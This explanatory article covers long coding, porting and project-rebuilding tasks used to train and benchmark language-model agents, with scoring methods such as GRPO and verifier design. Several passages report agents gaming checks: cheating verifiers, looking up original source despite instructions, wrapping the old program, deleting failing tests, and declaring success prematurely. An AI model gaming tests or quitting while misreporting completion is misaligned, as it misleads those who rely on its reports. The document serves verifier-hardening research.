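# Long coding and research tasks with checkable end states, and how they are used to train agents to persist

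## What these training tasks are and why they might teach persistence

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, run commands and edit code, and that chooses its next action based on the results. Developers train such agents partly on tasks whose end state a program or another model can check. The agent works in a sealed copy of a computer system, and an automatic check of the system's final state produces a score. The longest of these tasks take hours and result in a complete piece of work, such as a new feature in a large program, a program rewritten in another language, or a replication of a research paper. Developers also hope the tasks will teach agents to persist, because agents often quit early. In a 2026 talk, Conffab's *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*, Zixuan Li of the Chinese developer Z.ai complained that a model told to optimise something tends to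 stop at an early stage and report success. An agent that earns credit only for the finished state might lose that habit.

### One task from instruction to score

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has agents port RubyJournal, a blog application of about 4,000 lines, from the programming language Ruby to Rust. The task is part of a benchmark, so it measures agents and does not train them, but a training task is built the same way.

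The agent starts with a written instruction and a container, an isolated software system that holds the starting files. The instruction specifies the outcome but not the method. The agent can then spend hours reading, writing Rust, running commands and testing its own work. The hidden checks start only after the agent submits or time runs out. The Ruby original and the Rust port run side by side, receive the same requests, and must agree at 22 points. For example, their pages must have the same HTML tag structure, and the port must throttle clients that send requests too often, as the original does. A replay of 2,000 requests follows, then a test with 30 simultaneous clients. A port that fails any check scores zero, the same as an empty folder.

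Researchers call the complete attempt a rollout, and they call the container's final condition the end state. The score depends on the end state, not on the commands or reasoning that led to it. The agent decides when the attempt is over, unless time runs out first. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), for instance, the agent submits by printing a fixed phrase, and a hidden grader then passes or fails its code. An agent that prints the phrase when it could still have finished the job has quit, regardless of what it writes in its closing message.

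A task packaged for training in this way is an environment. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), researchers at Beihang University and two other institutions write it as e = (I, W, V, O):

- I is the instruction.
- W is the workspace, meaning the container with its files and installed software.
- V is the verifier, the tests or judge that turn the end state into a score between 0 and 1.
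- O is a reference solution, which the agent never sees. It proves that somebody can solve the task and that the verifier accepts a solution.

The agent receives only I and W. The harness is the software that connects the model to the workspace. It gives the model its tools, manages how much of the history the model receives, and can end an attempt early. Terminology varies in the industry. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI, use "environment" for the workspace and the available actions, and "task" for the prompt and its grader.

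### Imitation and reinforcement learning

A developer can use a set of environments to train a model by imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning. A strong model, the teacher, attempts the tasks. The developer keeps the attempts that scored well and trains a second model to reproduce the teacher's actions step by step. The Beihang group used Qwen3.8-Max as the teacher. It made five attempts in each of 10,159 environments, and after discarding low-scoring attempts, the group kept 10,947 attempts from 5,577 environments. A much smaller model trained on those attempts improved from 23.8 to 46.4 percent on NL2Repo-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent writes a whole software project from a description.

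A student model trained by imitation also learns to stop where the teacher stopped. If every kept attempt ends in a finished project, the student sees only examples of finishing. The Beihang filter probably let in some unfinished projects, since it kept about 22 percent of all attempts, while the share earning full marks ranged from 23.0 percent on the smallest projects to 13.4 percent on the largest. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that a smaller, well-chosen set of long attempts gave higher reliability than the full set, so adding more long examples doesn't guarantee a better student.

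Reinforcement learning makes use of the failures as well. Here the model in training makes its own attempts, and the developer adjusts it so that the actions in better attempts become more likely. A common family of methods compares several attempts at the same task with one another. The best known is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *F-GRPO* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). Each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

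advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every step in an attempt inherits that attempt's advantage. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more probable and steps with a negative one less probable.

If one attempt in a group of four at the blog port succeeds, the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. The success gets 0.75 / 0.433 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433.

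| Attempt | What happened | Score | Advantage | Advantage had attempt 1 failed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished the port | 1 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 2 | Quit after ten minutes | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | Worked for five hours, failed one check | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 4 | Ran out of time | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |

The last column shows why the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The mean is then 0, every score equals the mean, and every advantage is 0 divided by ε. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, stress that this zero is exact and not merely small, so hours of computing leave the model unchanged. A group in which every attempt succeeds gives the same zero. The chance that a group contains a success therefore strongly affects how much computing training needs. Where successes are rare,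 *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes an update that depends on the one or two attempts that happened to succeed. In the table, it depends on attempt 1, including any lucky guesses in it.

Not all developers divide by the standard deviation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor code editor, describes leaving this step out because it magnifies trivial differences when every attempt in a group is equally correct. Without it, the four advantages would be +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each of the three failures, so the failures would still be treated identically.

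### The argument for persistence and its gap

These tasks might teach persistence if only the completed state earns reward. An agent that stops early then earns nothing, while one that continues has some chance of earning the reward. As long as continuing carries no penalty, it is never worse than stopping. Over many tasks, training should favour whatever gets an agent to the end, including rechecking its work and recovering from its mistakes.

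In an early essay on the idea, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) proposed training models to duplicate existing software from a specification and testing whether the copy matches the original exactly. They expected such tasks to give models practice at working through obstacles, where current models settle for something that looks good enough. The essay is a forecast and reports no experiment, and its authors build training environments for a living.

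In the table, attempt 2 quit after ten minutes and attempt 3 failed after five hours, yet they score the same. *Learning from Failures* (2026) points out that once a group contains a success, GRPO gives all the failures the same negative advantage, however close some of them came. This is worse for persistence than giving no credit, because attempt 3 may contain hundreds of sound steps, and the update makes each of them a little less likely.

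So training doesn't reward persistence directly. It reinforces long effort only when the attempts in a group that kept going were also the ones that succeeded, which isn't always the case. On another task from Desai and colleagues, moving a robotics model from one machine-learning framework to another, the median passing attempt used 2.2 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), while the median failing attempt used 9.0 million. Training on groups like that would favour the short attempts, which would be right if the long ones were mostly unproductive.

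If each passed check earned partial credit, attempt 3 would score far higher than attempt 2, and a group of attempts with no finished port could still provide a training signal. But the agent would also be rewarded for unfinished work, so the argument that stopping early earns nothing would no longer hold.

The argument also assumed that the agent loses no reward by continuing, but some developers penalize longer work. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort, measured in a mixture of tokens, tool calls and turns, so that its agent answers easy requests quickly. At effort x, one more unit adds (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty, where k and q set the curve, so a late tool call in a long session adds less than an early one. If such a penalty also applies to failed attempts, a group in which every attempt fails still produces a training signal, which rewards failing sooner. Cursor also encourages persistence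 by deducting reward when the agent writes a to-do list and leaves items undone, which is about as direct an incentive to persist as anyone has described.

It is unclear whether failed attempts should receive different scores. Yang and colleagues tested this with small models on simulated online shopping and household chores, where the chore episodes ran for 20 to 50 steps. When every attempt in a group failed, they gave higher advantages to attempts in which more of the steps reached something new, and results improved over the standard methods. They then resumed failed attempts from the exact point where each had ended. Those that had seen more were only slightly more likely to succeed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Rewarding exploration therefore helped, but the amount of exploration did not show how close an attempt had come to success. It may not show this in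 a five-hour coding task either. There is also evidence that scoring only outcomes can be enough. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) presents an agent that led the trained systems in its comparison on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, though those systems differed in model and harness. Neither experiment involved coding tasks of several hours, so the question remains open for those tasks.

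### Quitting and being unable

An agent can miss the end state because it stopped too early or because it lacked the ability to get there. Persistence here means continuing to do useful work until the end state is reached or shown to be out of reach. Premature stopping means ending the attempt, or declaring it done or impossible, while achievable work remains. A failure is due to premature stopping rather than a lack of ability if the same agent would have finished had something made it carry on.

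Records of failed attempts show only roughly how often agents fail because they give up rather than because they lack ability. Desai and colleagues had a language model sort 53 failed attempts at the blog port by cause. It attributed 36 to faulty code, 8 to running out of time, 6 to attempts to cheat the verifier, and 3 to stopping early. These counts make ability look like a much bigger problem than persistence, but the labelling rules could hide early stopping. Each attempt could have only one label, and faulty code took precedence over early stopping. Faulty code also included functions that the agent had left as a "to do" note. An attempt in which the agent skipped a third of the application and submitted would probably be labelled faulty code, so 3 is better read as a minimum.

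Every gain from training is ambiguous in the same way. The Beihang group's student model nearly doubled its score on whole projects, which could mean that it gives up less, writes better code, or both.

### How long is a long task?

The usual measure of a task's length is the time a human expert would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it for its "time horizon", the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A sixteen-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for sixteen hours. In SWE-Marathon, the task writers estimate that the 20 tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, while the agents get between 2 and 10.

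The time a task takes a person can be a misleading measure of what it demands of an agent. In the talk *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, Garg (2026), who heads a company that makes training environments, gives the example of changing the colours throughout a huge spreadsheet. This could take a person days by hand, but an agent can do it with one short script, so the task doesn't require persistence.

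In the talk that Conffab published, Li raised a different problem with using the agent's own running time, which is that it depends on the hardware. On the fastest chips, a model may finish in seconds what takes hours elsewhere. He would rather count tokens or turns, where a turn is one response from the model, usually with a tool call.

The number of tokens used, however, depends on the harness. In tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt in one harness and 4.8 million in another. Across all attempts, the models wrote only about 0.5 percent of the tokens. The rest was input, largely the earlier history of the attempt, which the harness resends with every call.

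Tasks labeled "long-horizon" vary widely in turn count. The median attempt in the Beihang group's training examples took 64 turns, and the median project had 4,200 lines. *KLong* (2026), on agents that replicate research papers, puts such replications at roughly ten times the running time and turns of ordinary long tasks. Results from 64-turn attempts are weak evidence of how an agent behaves in its sixth hour. A high number on any of these measures also doesn't prove persistence. Li calls it a misconception that longer runs mean a stronger model, since a model that needs 800 rounds has no advantage over one that needs three.

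### From single bugs to whole projects

The tasks quickly grew from single repairs to whole projects. SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues presented in 2024, asked models to fix single reported issues in real code. In two later versions, the typical reference repair changes only 7 to 10 lines. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith then supplied repair tasks of this kind for training, with 59,136 from 223 code repositories in SWE-smith alone. In 2026, Epoch AI and METR made *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild 25 entire programs without seeing the original source, and the Beihang group produced thousands of whole-project training environments. By then, models had little room to improve on the older tests. In the Beihang group's comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, and 75.3 on writing whole projects.

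## Building feature and whole-repository tasks from existing code

Writing an environment by hand takes a long time, mostly because somebody has to write the reference solution, which means building the same feature or project the agent is supposed to build. Developers avoid this by starting from code that already works. They remove anything from a few dozen lines to the whole program, describe what the removed code did, and have the agent write it again. The removed code becomes the reference solution.

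### Mining merged changes

The smallest tasks come from the history of open-source projects. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer who wants to change a project submits a pull request, a set of edits that the project's maintainers can review and merge. Many pull requests respond to an issue, a written bug report or feature request. If a merged pull request also adds tests, most of an environment already exists. The issue can serve as the instruction, the edited code as the reference solution, and the tests as the verifier.

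The builder also needs a workspace, which is a container where the project's tests run. It holds the project as it stood just before the change, along with all the software it depends on. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to set this up. The agent inspects the project, tries to install it, and revises its installation script after each error until the test suite runs. It does this once per project, and the group reuses the script for every other change from that project.

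The group then separates the pull request's test files from its other edits and runs the full test suite twice, first with the new tests and the old code, then with the new code added. Suppose that of 400 tests, 3 fail in the first run and pass in the second, 395 pass both times, and 2 fail both times. The 3 are fail-to-pass tests, and an agent whose code passes them has presumably done the work. The 395 are pass-to-pass tests, and if they still pass, the agent has presumably broken nothing else. The other 2 give no information about the agent's work. The group drops any change that has no fail-to-pass test, since an agent could get a full score on it by doing nothing.

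Each task takes little work to build because developers have already written the code, the tests and usually the description, but most pull requests are unusable. Badertdinov and colleagues started with 29.5 million, of which 8.6 million came with tests. About 806,000 of those had a linked issue. Filtering by licence and project popularity left about 584,000, of which 41,349 installed properly and had a fail-to-pass test. Removing those with unclear issues left 32,079, or about one in 920 of the original pull requests.

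Installation is expensive, and a single try succeeded on only about 20 percent of projects. When Badertdinov and colleagues tested their agent on 103 tasks, allowing ten tries instead of one raised the success rate from 27 to 63 percent, so a builder can get more tasks by paying for more computing. The group also released more than 120,000 additional tasks that don't need a linked issue, with descriptions that a model wrote from the pull requests.

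Descriptions are a weak point of mined tasks, because the people who write the issues already know the project and often leave out details the tests require. In the clarity check, three language models judge each issue, and the group keeps it only if all three find it clear enough to work from. When the group tested its prompt against human labels, 83 percent of the issues the prompt flagged as vague were in fact vague, but it flagged only about a tenth of all the vague issues.

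Even a clear issue may not name the function that the tests call, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore supply the names that the tests use, with their inputs and outputs. Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar step, which adds requirements to the instruction so that the model's code fits the tests. Z.ai built more than 10,000 environments from issues and pull requests in nine programming languages and used them for reinforcement learning. Containers sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the model, so Z.ai records why each attempt failed and excludes attempts that failed because of these crashes from training.

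Audits have found faults in such tests, and mining also leaves out any change that came without tests. It excludes systems that need several services or an external database, because each task must fit in one container. It also produces few large tasks. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines in 3 files, and nine in ten change no more than 181 lines. Tasks this small give an agent few opportunities to quit halfway, but they can still be hard. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 25 percent of a sample of 300 on a single attempt, although some of the failures came from faults in the tasks.

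### Removing a working feature

Most working code has no issue or pull request that describes it well. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks from source code alone. An agent searches a project for a feature that users can call and whose effects they can observe, such as the output of a command. It deletes the core of that feature and adjusts the surrounding code so that the project is a sensible starting point. Then it specifies in writing the inputs, the required behaviour and the public interfaces. The solver can choose its own algorithms and internal functions.

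An agent also writes the tests by running the original code on a range of inputs and recording what happens. The recordings include incidental details, so if the original printed "File missing", a test might reject a solution that prints "No such file". The agent therefore compares each check with the task statement and loosens any that are stricter than the statement requires. If the statement specifies the type of an error but not its wording, the test checks only the type.

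The group then puts every task through a series of filters, and this is where much of the computing goes:

- The tests run in six fresh containers. They must fail in the two with the feature missing and pass in the four with the original code restored.
- An agent tries to cheat, by searching the workspace for compiled files, caches or other copies of the deleted code. The group rejects the task if a second review confirms that the leak works.
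- A coding agent makes four honest attempts, and a reviewing agent judges whether each solution meets the statement. If the tests pass a bad solution or fail a good one, the group rejects the task.
- A leading model makes several more attempts, and the group keeps the task only if some succeed and some fail.

The last filter suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of attempts with identical scores. But it also removes every task that the leading model never finished, probably including many of the longest ones. Ye and colleagues point out that a task nobody solves may be very difficult or broken, and that the two can't be distinguished from the results alone. They chose to remove both kinds.

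This left 5,545 tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages. The median reference solution is 142 lines, about four times the size of a mined change, and half of the solutions are between 66 and 305 lines. The group used GRPO to train MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, on these tasks. The model made 32 attempts at each task, with up to 500 turns per attempt, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if it passed the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The group then tested the model on repairing issues (DeepSWE), building whole programs (ProgramBench), working at a command line (Terminal-Bench) and 200 new tasks from the group's own pipeline.

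| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 10.0 | 21.7 |
| ProgramBench | 4.5 | 21.5 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 63.7 | 72.2 |
| New CodeMidas tasks | 35.0 | 44.7 |

Scores also rose on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of changes to existing projects, and on RepoZero, which tests translation from C to Rust. The ProgramBench gain is the most interesting for long tasks, because the model was trained on features of about 142 lines and became better at writing entire programs. But the ProgramBench score is the share of programs that pass at least 95 percent of their tests, so some of those programs still have faults.

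The model got better at whole programs while taking fewer turns. Its average attempt on ProgramBench fell from 155 turns to 123, while on SWE-bench Pro it rose from 37 to 50. On both benchmarks, the trained model read and searched much more of the project before its first edit. On the group's own tasks, attempts in which the model wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task. This correlation doesn't prove that the checks caused the success, but it is consistent with an agent that has learned to look for unfinished work.

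The filters seem to be worth using. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on about 8,000 tasks that hadn't been cleaned or filtered, it scored about 17.1 percent on DeepSWE, compared with 17.6 percent when they used only 1,000 filtered tasks. The comparison removes all the checks at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

A builder who uses this procedure must run repeated attempts at every candidate before training begins. The procedure also leaves out features whose effects don't appear in a program's output, return values or stored state. And the agent never has to design a program, because the rest of the project is already there.

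### Rebuilding a whole project

If the builder removes all the code, the agent also has to decide how to organise the program and make the parts work together. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), the whole-project benchmark on which the Beihang group tested its student model, has 104 tasks of this kind. People wrote the specifications by working backwards from existing Python libraries, and experts checked them. The agent receives a specification and an empty folder. Its score is the share of the original library's tests that its version passes, averaged over all the tasks.

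Producing thousands of such tasks for training requires automation. In *From Repositories to Training Environments*, the Beihang group describes a pipeline called RepoFactory, in which Qwen3.8-Max does the construction work:

1. The pipeline searches for public Python projects with a test suite, at least five code files and fewer than 40,000 lines. It skips projects from established benchmarks and projects that need outside services, a graphical interface or special hardware.
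2. An agent installs each project in a container. The project stays in the pool only if all its tests pass in a fresh copy of that container without network access.
3. A scanner lists every public class, function and method, with its inputs, outputs and errors. It also lists every name that the tests import from the project.
4. The model writes a specification of what the project does and how its files fit together, plus an interface list of the public functions and classes that the agent must provide.
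5. The pipeline compares these documents with the names that the tests import. If a name is missing, the model revises the documents.
6. The pipeline puts the specification in a clean container with the required software. The original code and the tests stay out of the agent's reach.

The interface list in the fourth step prevents a common kind of false failure. For example, the original tests might import a function `parse_date` from `dates.py`. If an agent writes a correct date parser but calls it `read_date` and puts it in `utils.py`, every test that imports `parse_date` will fail before the parser runs. The list specifies which names to use and where to put them, but it also reveals part of the design. The specifications in *NL2Repo-Bench* contain similar lists and average about 18,800 tokens, so an agent that builds a library "from scratch" has a long and detailed design to follow.

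### How RepoFactory improves its own tasks

Many candidates fail at this point because of a mistake in their construction, and others work but require little effort from the agent. The Beihang group therefore has an agent revise each candidate to raise a score:

Q = A × C × S

- A stands for validity. It is 1 if the reference solution gets full marks and the untouched workspace gets zero. Otherwise it is 0, which makes Q zero too.
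- C stands for coupling and equals R / N². N is the number of functions in the reference solution. R is the number of ordered pairs of functions in which the first can reach the second through a chain of calls. Each function also counts as reaching itself.
- S stands for scope and equals log₁₀(LOC) + log₁₀(1 + D) − 2. LOC is the number of lines of source code, and D is the number of outside packages that the project uses directly.

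A valid project with 100 functions, 600 reachable pairs, 4,200 lines and 9 dependencies has a coupling of 600 / 100² = 0.06 and a scope of 3.62 + 1 − 2 = 2.62. So Q = 1 × 0.06 × 2.62 = 0.157.

Now suppose the construction agent doubles the project by adding a second component of the same size that never calls the first and needs no new packages. The project now has 200 functions and 1,200 reachable pairs, so C falls to 0.03. Its 8,400 lines raise S only to 2.92. Q falls to 0.088, although the agent would have twice as much code to write. The formula gives higher scores to projects whose functions depend on one another, where a mistake in one can break many others.

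The agent first repairs any invalid candidate. It then works on C if C is below 0.01 and on S if S is below 0.5, and after that it chooses which to raise. Both minimums are low. Every function reaches itself, so any project with 100 functions or fewer automatically meets the minimum for C, and about 320 lines of code with no dependencies are enough to meet the minimum for S. The loop runs for up to 12 rounds and keeps a revision meant to raise C or S only if the environment is still valid and the chosen value increased.

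The agent may repair a task by rewriting the specification, the tests and even the reference solution. In a trial on 500 projects, the Beihang group got 169 valid environments without repairs and 347 when it allowed up to three. After such repairs, the finished task can differ from the program the original developers wrote. ProgramGym, a pipeline for reproducing programs, instead keeps the reference solution fixed and strengthens the tests around it.

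The loop takes little compute because all the measurements come from running the tests and analysing the code, so nobody has to attempt the task. But Q does not measure test strength, meaning how reliably the tests reject a wrong solution. A verifier with one trivial test would satisfy A as long as the reference solution passed it and the empty workspace failed it. The projects come with an average of about 200 tests each, which makes this less likely, but the agent trying to raise the score can also edit those tests.

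### What the whole-project tasks taught

The Beihang student model rose from 23.8 to 46.4 percent on NL2Repo-Bench. Without the revision loop, it reached 41.3 percent, so 17.5 of the 22.6 points came from the basic tasks and 5.1 from improving them. Gains on the four other benchmarks ranged from 1.3 to 6.8 points.

The Beihang group also collected the same teacher's attempts on six existing sets of tasks, mostly repairs, and trained the same model on each set separately. Those models scored between 22.6 and 25.2 percent on NL2Repo-Bench, about the same as the model without this training. This is good evidence that repair tasks don't teach a model of this kind to build whole projects. The evidence that RepoFactory teaches a general skill is weaker, because its tasks closely resemble the benchmark. Both ask for a Python project from a long specification with an interface list, and both use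 the original project's tests, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

The student only imitated Qwen3.8-Max, so none of this was reinforcement learning. The group kept attempts that scored above 0.5, so some of the student's examples may have been projects that failed nearly half their tests. The benchmark score doesn't show whether that did any harm, because the benchmark also gives partial credit. A model could score 46.4 percent without finishing any project. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best average score was 40.2 percent, and no model passed all the tests for more than 5 of the 104 libraries.

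In *DeNovoSWE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 4,818 tasks of the same type and examined the effect of keeping unfinished attempts. They left the reference solution unchanged and focused on the description. One agent drafted a chapter for each of the project's capabilities, another listed what was missing, and a third repaired it. To decide what the description had to cover, they ran the project's tests and recorded which functions the tests reached. They required test coverage above 50 percent, and the average was 85.5 percent. Before each attempt, they deleted the project's history and any cached copies, and during the attempt they blocked commands that would download the original.

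When Zhao and colleagues kept only attempts that passed at least 95 percent of the tests, their student scored 25.0 percent on NL2Repo-Bench. Lowering the bar to 60 percent raised the score to 26.4. The best result, 27.1, came from a sliding bar that required 90 percent on the easiest projects and 60 percent on the hardest. A strict bar removes most of the hard projects, so the student learns mainly from easy ones. The differences are small, but they count against showing a student only finished work. The average scores don't show whether the student trained with the 60 percent bar also became more willing to stop at 60 percent.

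The untrained model scored 23.5 percent in this experiment, so the gain was 3.6 points, compared with 22.6 points for RepoFactory. The two groups used different teachers and harnesses, so the whole difference can't be credited to better environments. Zhao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher, which scores 38.5 percent on the benchmark in the Beihang group's comparison, while Qwen3.8-Max scores 55.9 percent.

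### Long in scope or long in hours?

The reference solutions grow from 34 lines for a mined change to 4,200 for a RepoFactory project, but attempts don't get longer by nearly as much. The attempts that the Beihang group kept had a median of 64 turns. If the teacher wrote 4,200 lines in that many turns, it would produce about 66 lines per turn. If each turn took a minute, which is only a guess, the attempt would take about an hour, while a person would probably need weeks to write the same project.

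Other attempts at whole programs have been much longer. *MindForge* built 562 environments in which an agent writes programs in compiled languages without seeing the original source code, and collected 1,001 attempts from the model GLM-5.2.

| Attempts | Work | Turns per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 on SWE-bench Pro, after CodeMidas training | Changing an existing project | 50 (mean) |
| Qwen3.8-Max in RepoFactory | Writing a Python project | 64 (median) |
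| MiMo-V2.5 on ProgramBench, after CodeMidas training | Writing a program | 123 (mean) |
| GLM-5.2 in MindForge | Writing a compiled program | 181 (mean) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on NL2Repo-Bench | Writing a Python library | 182 (mean) |

These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a few very long attempts can raise a mean well above the median, and models differ in how much they do per turn. But they suggest that RepoFactory's tasks are long mainly in scope. The pipeline selects for size and coupling, and a strong teacher can often write a large, connected project quickly. The group's own experiments support this. When it revised 1,000 environments only to raise S, the attempts became longer, and a student that learned from them improved from 30.2 to 32.9 percent between the third and twelfth rounds. When it raised only C, the attempts became shorter, but the tasks still became more useful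 for training, and the student improved from 30.2 to 32.5 percent.

A whole-project task can still reveal whether an agent gives up. In the December 2025 tests on *NL2Repo-Bench*, GPT-5 did not declare the work finished in 84.5 percent of tasks, usually because it stopped to ask the user whether to continue when no one was there to answer. Qwen3-Thinking, by contrast, declared success within 100 turns in 49 percent of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 never did that, and it failed to reach a conclusion in only 1.9 percent. *NL2Repo-Bench* counts any declaration of success within 100 turns as early termination, regardless of how much work was left. Under that rule, the median attempt among those the Beihang group used as models of good work would probably count as quitting early.

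## Building migration and port tasks, with the old program as the check

A migration moves working software to another programming language, a newer version of its language, or a different internal design. It suits automatic checking because the old program shows what correct behaviour is. RepoFactory needed a long specification and an interface list before an agent could write code that passed the tests. In a migration, a task builder can run the old program on any input, record what it does, and require the new program to do the same. Adding another thousand tests takes little beyond computing time. If the tests check only outputs, the agent can also name and arrange its functions however it likes.

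The agent can often run the old program too. At any point, it can compare both versions on the same input and see what still differs, so it doesn't have to guess how much work remains.

### Four kinds of migration

| Task | What the agent receives | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Version upgrade | Source code and tests | The project builds and passes its tests on the new version |
| Port | Source code in the old language | A program in the new language gives the same outputs |
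| Refactoring | Source code and tests | The code has a new structure and the same behaviour |
| Rebuild | An executable and its manual | New source code compiles to a program with the same behaviour |

*MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers version upgrades with 5,102 projects written for Java 8, which agents must move to Java 17 or 21. Every project passes its checks under Java 8, and the agent must change it so that it passes the same checks under the newer version. The main check is a command that builds the project and runs its tests. Many different changes could pass, so the benchmark needs no reference solution.

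The completion rate depends heavily on what counts as finished. On a harder subset of 300 projects, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.67 percent of the upgrades. When Liu and colleagues also required the latest major version of every outside package, the figure fell to 53.33 percent, a difference of 55 projects.

The old program may also have few tests or none. Almost half of the projects that worked on Java 8 had no tests, so the group set them aside. The rest average about 7,700 lines of code and 35 tests. FreshBrew, a later benchmark with 228 projects, emphasizes test coverage more. JMigBench (2026) avoids running whole projects by working on single functions and comparing the agent's code with a human's Java 11 version.

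Refactoring needs an extra check, because the old tests pass before the agent has done anything. If the task is to split one 5,000-line file into modules, an agent that submits the file unchanged passes every behaviour test. The verifier must also check the structure, for example that the modules exist and that no file exceeds a set length. An agent could pass those checks by cutting the file at arbitrary points, so a good structural check is harder to write than a parity test.

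In a rebuild, the agent never sees the source code. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 such tasks, from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg. The agent can run the original program but can't read its file, and it has no internet access. It may write the new program in any language. MirrorCode's tasks are also rebuilds.

### Checking one port

Suppose a builder wants an agent to port an invoicing program from Python to Rust. The builder gathers 2,000 input files, including empty and malformed ones, and runs the Python program on each, saving the printed text, the error messages, any files the program wrote, and the exit code, a number that signals success or failure. The Rust program later receives the same inputs, and the verifier runs a parity test for each one, comparing the new results with the saved ones.

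The simplest rule is that the port's output must match the old program's byte for byte. Desai and colleagues use it in about 560 tests for a port of a 70,000-line Java program. But the rule can reject a correct port that adds numbers in a different order, because computers store most decimal fractions approximately. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 typically gives 0.6000000000000001 in that order and 0.6 in the reverse order. The builder can therefore accept an average that differs from the old one by no more than a small tolerance, such as 0.000001. The tolerance must suit the quantity. If the builder allowed a difference of 0.01 on totals, a port that lost a cent on every invoice would pass.

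Some output changes from run to run, such as the date or a random invoice number. The builder can find these cases by running the Python program twice on the same file and looking for differences. One solution is to set the clock to a fixed time and give the random number generator a fixed seed. If the port can't reproduce the old generator, the verifier can check only the form of the number, for example that it has eight digits. Deleting the whole test is easier, but then nothing checks the rest of that output.

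A port can match the original program's outputs and still be too slow to use. Yang, Lieret and colleagues acknowledge that a rebuilt program could pass all their tests while running orders of magnitude slower than the original. Our builder could time both programs on the same machine and fail a port that takes more than twice as long. It makes sense to apply the time limit only after the outputs match, since a program that does nothing would also meet it.

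Parity testing also turns the old program's mistakes into requirements. If the Python program rounds a tax amount incorrectly, the port must make the same mistake to pass. The task is fair because the agent can discover the mistake by running the original, but the owner might want it fixed. The builder has to decide which behaviours the port should keep, and remove the tests for the others.

### Migrations that only look complete

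The shortest way to pass a parity test is to call the old program. A few lines of Rust could pass each invoice to the Python version and print the result, and the outputs would match. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions given to agents for ProgramBench tasks, which forbid wrapping the executable or installing the original tool and warn that the record of a cheating attempt will go on "an online wall of shame". *GitSwarm* (2026), which has several agents build on one another's work, also forbids submissions that depend on the original program at runtime. A builder can enforce this rule by removing the old program from the container before the hidden tests start.

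Copying is harder to prevent when the agent has internet access. Yang, Lieret and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. Nine language-model judges checked each attempt for wrappers and searches for the original source code. A majority of the judges flagged 36 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts, 21 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's, 20 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's and 1 percent of GPT-5 mini's. Most cases involved looking up the source code. For the three models with high rates, the judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of tasks, so they are a poor substitute for disconnecting the container.

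An agent can also leave part of the old code in use. In a port, it might translate the easy functions and call the old library for the difficult ones. In an upgrade from Java 8 to Java 17, it might change nothing of substance and leave the project targeting Java 8. The tests still pass on Java 17, because its tools can compile programs for Java 8. Compiled Java files carry a version number, 52 for Java 8 and 61 for Java 17. Liu and colleagues use this number to confirm that their starting projects target Java 8, and a verifier can use it to detect whether the agent's finished project still does.

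If an old test fails after the migration, the agent can make the test suite pass by deleting that test. Liu and colleagues therefore check the test methods and the number of tests as well as the test results. This catches a deleted test but could miss one that the agent has emptied. It is safer to keep a separate copy of the original tests, change only what the new version requires, and run that copy at the end.

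### The Bun port

In May 2026, a team of agents running Claude models ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that they moved 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner isn't an independent source, because he created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. A training task could use the same kind of end state, although this project wasn't a training environment.

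Bun's test suite, which contains about a million assertions, is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner planned a close translation that changed behaviour as little as possible, and his last major goal was to get the entire existing suite to pass.

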